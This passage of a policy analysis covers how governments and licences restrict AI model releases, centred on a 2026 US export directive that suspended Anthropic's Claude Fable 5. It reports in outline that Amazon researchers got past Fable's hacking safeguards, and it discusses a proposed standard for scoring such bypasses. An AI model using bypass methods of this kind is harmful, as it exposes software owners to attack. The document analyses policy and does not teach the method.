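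A developer that only puts weights on Hugging Face, which people in mainland China can't normally reach, is not offering a service to the Chinese public. The Measures don't expressly settle whether a developer offers one by publishing weights on ModelScope, a Chinese site where Tencent published Hy3 on the day of its release. The better reading is that the developer doesn't, because a file generates nothing by itself, and that the company that runs a public chatbot with the weights has to apply.

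A Chinese developer can therefore release weights abroad before regulators approve its own chatbot at home. This gives it some reason to release abroad first, though developers also publish weights to win users and attract researchers. China also places the duty on a different company than the EU does. If a Shanghai firm builds a public chatbot on Alibaba's Qwen, that firm has to apply to the regulator. If a Berlin firm does the same, Alibaba is still the provider of the model under the AI Act, because its licence doesn't exclude the EU.

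### Who can still get the files

Territorial clauses mostly deter people who read licences and worry about breaking them. In *Hunyuan License?*, a post on a forum for users of image and video software, Arunderan asked whether someone in the EU could publish or sell videos made with HunyuanVideo, and passed on a rumour that a well-known creator had taken one down. The model files were available the whole time. A company with a legal department would be even more cautious, because a customer or investor might ask what its product is built on.

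Tencent would have difficulty enforcing the clause against an individual. Its agreement doesn't apply in the EU, so a user there could argue that they have no contract to break. Tencent would then have to rely on copyright, and courts have not settled whether copyright protects model weights, which software produces during training. It would also have to find the user. No developer is publicly known to have sued anyone over a clause of this kind.

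Meta has more control over the first download, because it asks people to fill in a form and can refuse Europeans. But anyone outside the EU who gets the files can repost them without the form. Similarly, when Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's app in January 2025, Italians could still download and run the R1 weights, or use them through another company's service.

European law may therefore have changed where some models are legally released, but it has had little effect on who can obtain them. Excluded businesses lose access to particular models but can usually use a free alternative.

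## When governments restrict who may use a new model

European law can keep a model out of Europe, but a developer's home government can stop the developer from offering it anywhere. The American government did this to Anthropic in June 2026, ten days after President Trump signed an order that made government review of new models voluntary. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited a launch at the government's request.

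### The June order

The White House's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days to set up a review scheme. They first had to design a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic spying, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer of such a model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days. The developer may also work with officials to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, that get the model early and can use it to find flaws in their own software.

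The 30 days come before the release to these partners, and the public release can come much later. Suppose a developer gives officials a model on 1 September and gives it to partners on 1 October. If the developer then waits four weeks for the partners to repair their software, the public gets the model on 29 October, 58 days after the review began. The order sets no limit on the partners' head start.

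Section 3(c) of the order rules out using the scheme as authority for a compulsory licence. But it doesn't limit officials' powers under other laws, and a developer can't go to court to enforce the order. Earlier drafts were stricter. One asked for 90 days, and Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* mentions reports of another that would have made the review compulsory.

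The White House announced on 3 August that the detailed framework was complete but did not publish it. An official told Axios that the government does not need to broadcast everything that is unclassified (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)). Companies at a briefing the next day could read the document but not copy or photograph it.

People who attended told Axios that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and that it doesn't clearly define either criterion. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment that logs everyone who uses it, and employees would have limited access. If this applies to the developer's own engineers, they would lose some use of their best model for up to a month. Officials also asked for models that are as close to release as possible, which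 leaves developers less unfinished work to do while they wait.

By mid-October the White House had still not published the framework, and it was unclear whether participating developers were allowed to share their models with foreign governments, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). The White House accord that six companies signed in September doesn't settle this, because it deals with their internal controls and audits.

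### Nineteen days without Fable

Anthropic launched two versions of the same model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was available to the public and had strong safeguards against hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was only available to members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that Anthropic had chosen to use its models to defend against hackers.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who could then use the models |
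|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launched both | The public (Fable 5); a few Glasswing partners (Mythos 5) |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department required a licence to give any foreign national access | No customers |
| 26 June | The department exempted listed partners and Anthropic's foreign staff, for Mythos 5 only | Selected US organisations (Mythos 5) |
| 30 June | The department lifted the controls | As before |
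| 1 July | Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 | The public worldwide (Fable 5); selected US organisations (Mythos 5) |

In his letter of 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report republished by News Times (2026). Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. and reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply.

The order applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to identify them. A developer that withholds a model from the EU can quickly, if imperfectly, block connections from European addresses. Blocking by location would not have worked here because the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States. A German engineer in Chicago may share an office, an internet connection and a company account with an American colleague, but only the American could lawfully use Fable.

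Even a good identity check would have left Anthropic at legal risk. If 2 million foreign nationals tried to use the model and the check wrongly admitted one in a thousand, 2,000 would get through, and the government could treat each case as an unlicensed export. Anthropic therefore shut off both models for everyone.

The letter also barred Anthropic's own foreign employees from using the model. Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that such a rule might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. A lasting rule of this kind would make an American developer's offices abroad less valuable, since most of their staff could not use its newest models.

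### Two accounts of the danger

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had got past Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, who had left his White House post by then, wrote that the method made "a cyber weapon" usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, a senior official told Politico that the government had turned to export controls only after pleading with Anthropic for hours to cooperate.

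Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow method, which amounted to asking Fable to read some software and fix its flaws. It later tested other models on the same material and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, found the same flaws. In the one case where Fable had shown how to exploit a flaw, every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

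More than 100 cybersecurity leaders also argued in an open letter that the skill was not unusual. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the method in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocks more of customers' harmless programming requests than before.

Anthropic's account is better documented, because Anthropic named the models it compared and the government published no evidence. But Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a lot of money at stake. Officials also knew less on 12 June than Anthropic did by the end of the month. Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, so a method that got past all of Fable's safeguards would have given the public access to Mythos's hacking skills. A pause of a few days to find out how much the method could bypass could have been reasonable.

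A rule based on nationality is harder to justify. An American criminal could have used the same method, and Anthropic could have kept serving him under the terms of the letter. Foreign hospitals and banks that had no part in the problem would have lost access even if Anthropic had been able to sort its users perfectly.

### Whether answering a question is an export

US export law covers sharing technology as well as shipping goods. Under the "deemed export" rule, an engineer who gives controlled technology to a foreigner in Ohio is treated as exporting it to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can also require a licence immediately by writing to a single company, without publishing a general rule. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making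 equipment to particular Chinese customers, but never as broadly as in the Anthropic directive.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds in the letter. A 2018 statute allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation requires a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. That regulation can hardly support a ban on Canadians and Germans, since it does not cover Canada or Germany.

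The larger dispute is whether a customer who uses a model receives any technology. A person who types a question into Fable gets an answer but never sees the weights or the code. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department advised companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export if the users received no code or technology. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend export controls to such access, which suggests that its members thought the department did not already have the power to restrict it.

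The government could reply that competitors can copy a model's abilities from its answers. In distillation, a competitor asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this reply probably wouldn't persuade a court. The deemed-export rule exempts the machine-readable version of a program, even though a skilled engineer can slowly reconstruct the original code from it. If sharing that version doesn't count as an export, sharing a model's answers probably shouldn't either, even though a competitor could use them for distillation.

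Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory that fits the law better. Export rules define technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helped someone build a cyberweapon might qualify. But that would justify controlling only those answers, not every use of the model, since an ordinary answer to a foreign user, such as a recipe, contains no such information.

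The department has a good case for controlling the weights but a weak one for controlling ordinary customers' access. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive. The department lifted the controls a week later, which solved the company's immediate problem but left open whether the government could impose them again.

In his final letter, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on procedures for future models and report malicious activity. He added that his department could restore the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises, according to DW. Anthropic has therefore accepted duties that no statute imposes on its competitors.

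### OpenAI's limited launch

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but the government asked it to start with a small group, and it agreed. About 20 organisations had access at first, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Stack. OpenAI released the models to the public on 9 July, the day after Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

Press reports called the first users government-approved, but OpenAI wrote only that it had shared their names with the government, so it is unclear whether officials chose these users, could reject them or simply knew who they were. OpenAI added that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

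The 13-day wait covered all three models in the series, including the mid-sized Terra. OpenAI said Terra performed about as well as GPT-5.5, which was already on sale, and cost half as much. Unless Terra was much better than GPT-5.5 at hacking, the wait delayed a price cut without keeping any dangerous new capability from users.

No directive forced OpenAI to wait, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic, and a company in that position will treat a request almost as an order. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued on the day of the launch that the supposedly voluntary scheme had become a licensing system in practice. The Center for American Progress, a liberal group that opposes much of what the administration does, made the same argument later that summer in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Adam Thierer of the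 R Street Institute, who generally wants less regulation, also made this complaint.

The comparison is fair for the few companies at the frontier, with one important difference. Licence applicants normally know what they have to prove and can appeal a refusal, but developers had neither advantage in June.

### Trusted access and who is left out

Developers used trusted access before the government took an interest in it. Anthropic gave an early version of Mythos to selected organisations in April after the model found thousands of previously unknown flaws in operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic wanted defenders to repair these flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

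OpenAI gives users different levels of access depending on their purpose. Claw Times describes three levels in OpenAI's cybersecurity programme. The ordinary GPT-5.5 has the usual safeguards, verified defenders get a version that refuses fewer of their requests, and those who protect critical infrastructure can apply for GPT-5.5-Cyber, which will carry out controlled attacks. OpenAI has also restricted GPT-Rosalind, a model for life sciences research, to selected organisations.

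These programmes can protect people who never use the model. If a partner in California repairs a flaw in a web browser, a user in Lisbon gets the repair with the next update. But that repair doesn't help with software that only a Portuguese hospital uses, and the hospital can't check that software with a model it isn't allowed to have. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by about four months, so attackers may soon be able to use a similar model.

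The choice of partners therefore matters a great deal to other countries. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost it within days because of the export directive. When the department allowed Mythos 5 to return on 26 June, every approved organisation was American. Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners when the controls ended.

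Members of the G7, the group of large democratic economies, discussed a trusted-partner scheme of their own that June. Such a scheme could give allied governments more certainty, but Chatham House warns that it would also deepen fears of a gap between countries with access and those without.

European officials had little leverage because they can fine a developer for breaking European rules but can't order it to supply a model that its own government has told it to withhold. In the period GovAI studied, European regulation delayed EU access to the best model of the day only once. By contrast, the American restrictions kept new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI out of general use in Europe within a single month.

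### The cost of not knowing

The June restrictions would have cost Anthropic about $245 million in revenue over the 19 days without Fable, at the $12.9 million a day assumed earlier for a new model. That is more than 80 times the largest fine for a single violation under any of the state laws. The loss may have been smaller because customers could still use Anthropic's older models.

Both interruptions were shorter than the 30 days the government may ask for under the order, so a fixed rule might not have been cheaper. But a developer can plan for a fixed rule. For example, if every review takes 30 days and a developer can do its own testing during 20 of them, it loses 10 days, or $129 million.

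Now suppose that instead of a fixed review, there is a one-in-four chance that officials block a new model for 60 days. The developer loses 15 days on average, or about $194 million. With these numbers, the risk of a block costs more than the fixed review whenever the chance of a block is above one in six. One summer is too little evidence to estimate that chance well.

An average also leaves out the effect on customers. A company that has built its customer service on a model will find a sudden loss of access harder to prepare for than a late launch. It may pay for a second supplier as a backup, or choose an older model that officials are unlikely to restrict. Fable had been on sale for only three days, so few businesses can have depended on it, but the same order six months after a launch would have done far more damage.

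The American government and Britain's AISI helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, but this didn't protect Anthropic. A developer that expects officials to act on a single report from a competitor or customer gains less from passing their tests and has a reason to tell them less. The Atlantic Council also raises this problem and proposes that the thresholds for review should not depend on information companies volunteer.

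The government could probably stop an established American developer from moving abroad to escape these controls, but a founder deciding where to start a company might now see them as a risk. Other governments can intervene just as abruptly, though, as China did when it blocked the sale of Manus.

### Why a government might want to look first

A developer can misjudge its own model in good faith. Anthropic and its outside testers spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards, yet Amazon's researchers found a way past some of them within days. That method seems to have been minor, but the next one might be serious. Intelligence agencies may also know things that no company can take into account, such as an enemy's plans or a weakness in the power grid.

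Developers have a weak incentive to delay a release when other people would bear most of the harm. A government review can also correct for this if officials have the skill to judge the risk.

Anthropic accepts that governments may sometimes restrict a model. Days before Lutnick's letter arrived, Dario Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably dangerous. He also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. His objection in June was to how the government had used its power. Even the Center for American Progress concedes that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate.

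But a review before release misses some of the risk. The break-in at Hugging Face that July involved a model OpenAI had no plans to release, and the August framework contained no process for companies to report such incidents publicly. The framework also doesn't cover Chinese developers, whose models anyone may be able to download. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer as saying the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for the Chinese models Kimi K3 and Qwen.

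### Favouritism and foreign rivals

When officials help choose a model's first users, they can favor their allies. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical case in which the Republican National Committee gets a new model before an election while the Democratic National Committee has to wait. No such case is known to have happened, but under an unpublished framework the Democrats might never find out.

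The government's treatment of Anthropic in June looks suspicious because the Pentagon had already labelled the company a supply chain risk, and the two were in court over the label. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls. The government also reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking capabilities.

Two weeks later, officials asked OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, to hold back a model, which weakens the charge somewhat. The companies may have fared differently because OpenAI agreed to a request and Anthropic, according to Sacks, refused one. It is unclear from the public record whether officials acted out of a genuine fear about security, a grudge, or some of both. Published criteria and a written explanation would have made it much easier to tell.

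RANE (2026), a risk consultancy, warned that the restrictions could hand Chinese developers a victory. A delay of two or three weeks is too short to do this by itself, because open-weight models have been months behind the leading models. Losing foreign customers' trust could matter more. A factory in Stuttgart that fears another sudden shutdown could download a Chinese model and run it on its own computers, where neither the US nor the Chinese government could switch it off. No sales figures yet show that many foreign customers have done so.

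The Atlantic Council proposes that Congress require a written finding of broad, continuing harm before the government suspends a model the public is using. Congress would see the finding within 48 hours, and the order would lapse after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. The time limit wouldn't have shortened the Fable suspension, which ended after 19 days. A written finding would have helped more, because Anthropic could have disputed it in the first week.

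Officials would still need a standard for deciding which discoveries are serious. Anthropic has begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score a method for getting past safeguards on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon method would have scored very low on the first criterion. But the standard would protect the companies that wrote it from a shutdown, so the government would need its own testers to check the scores.
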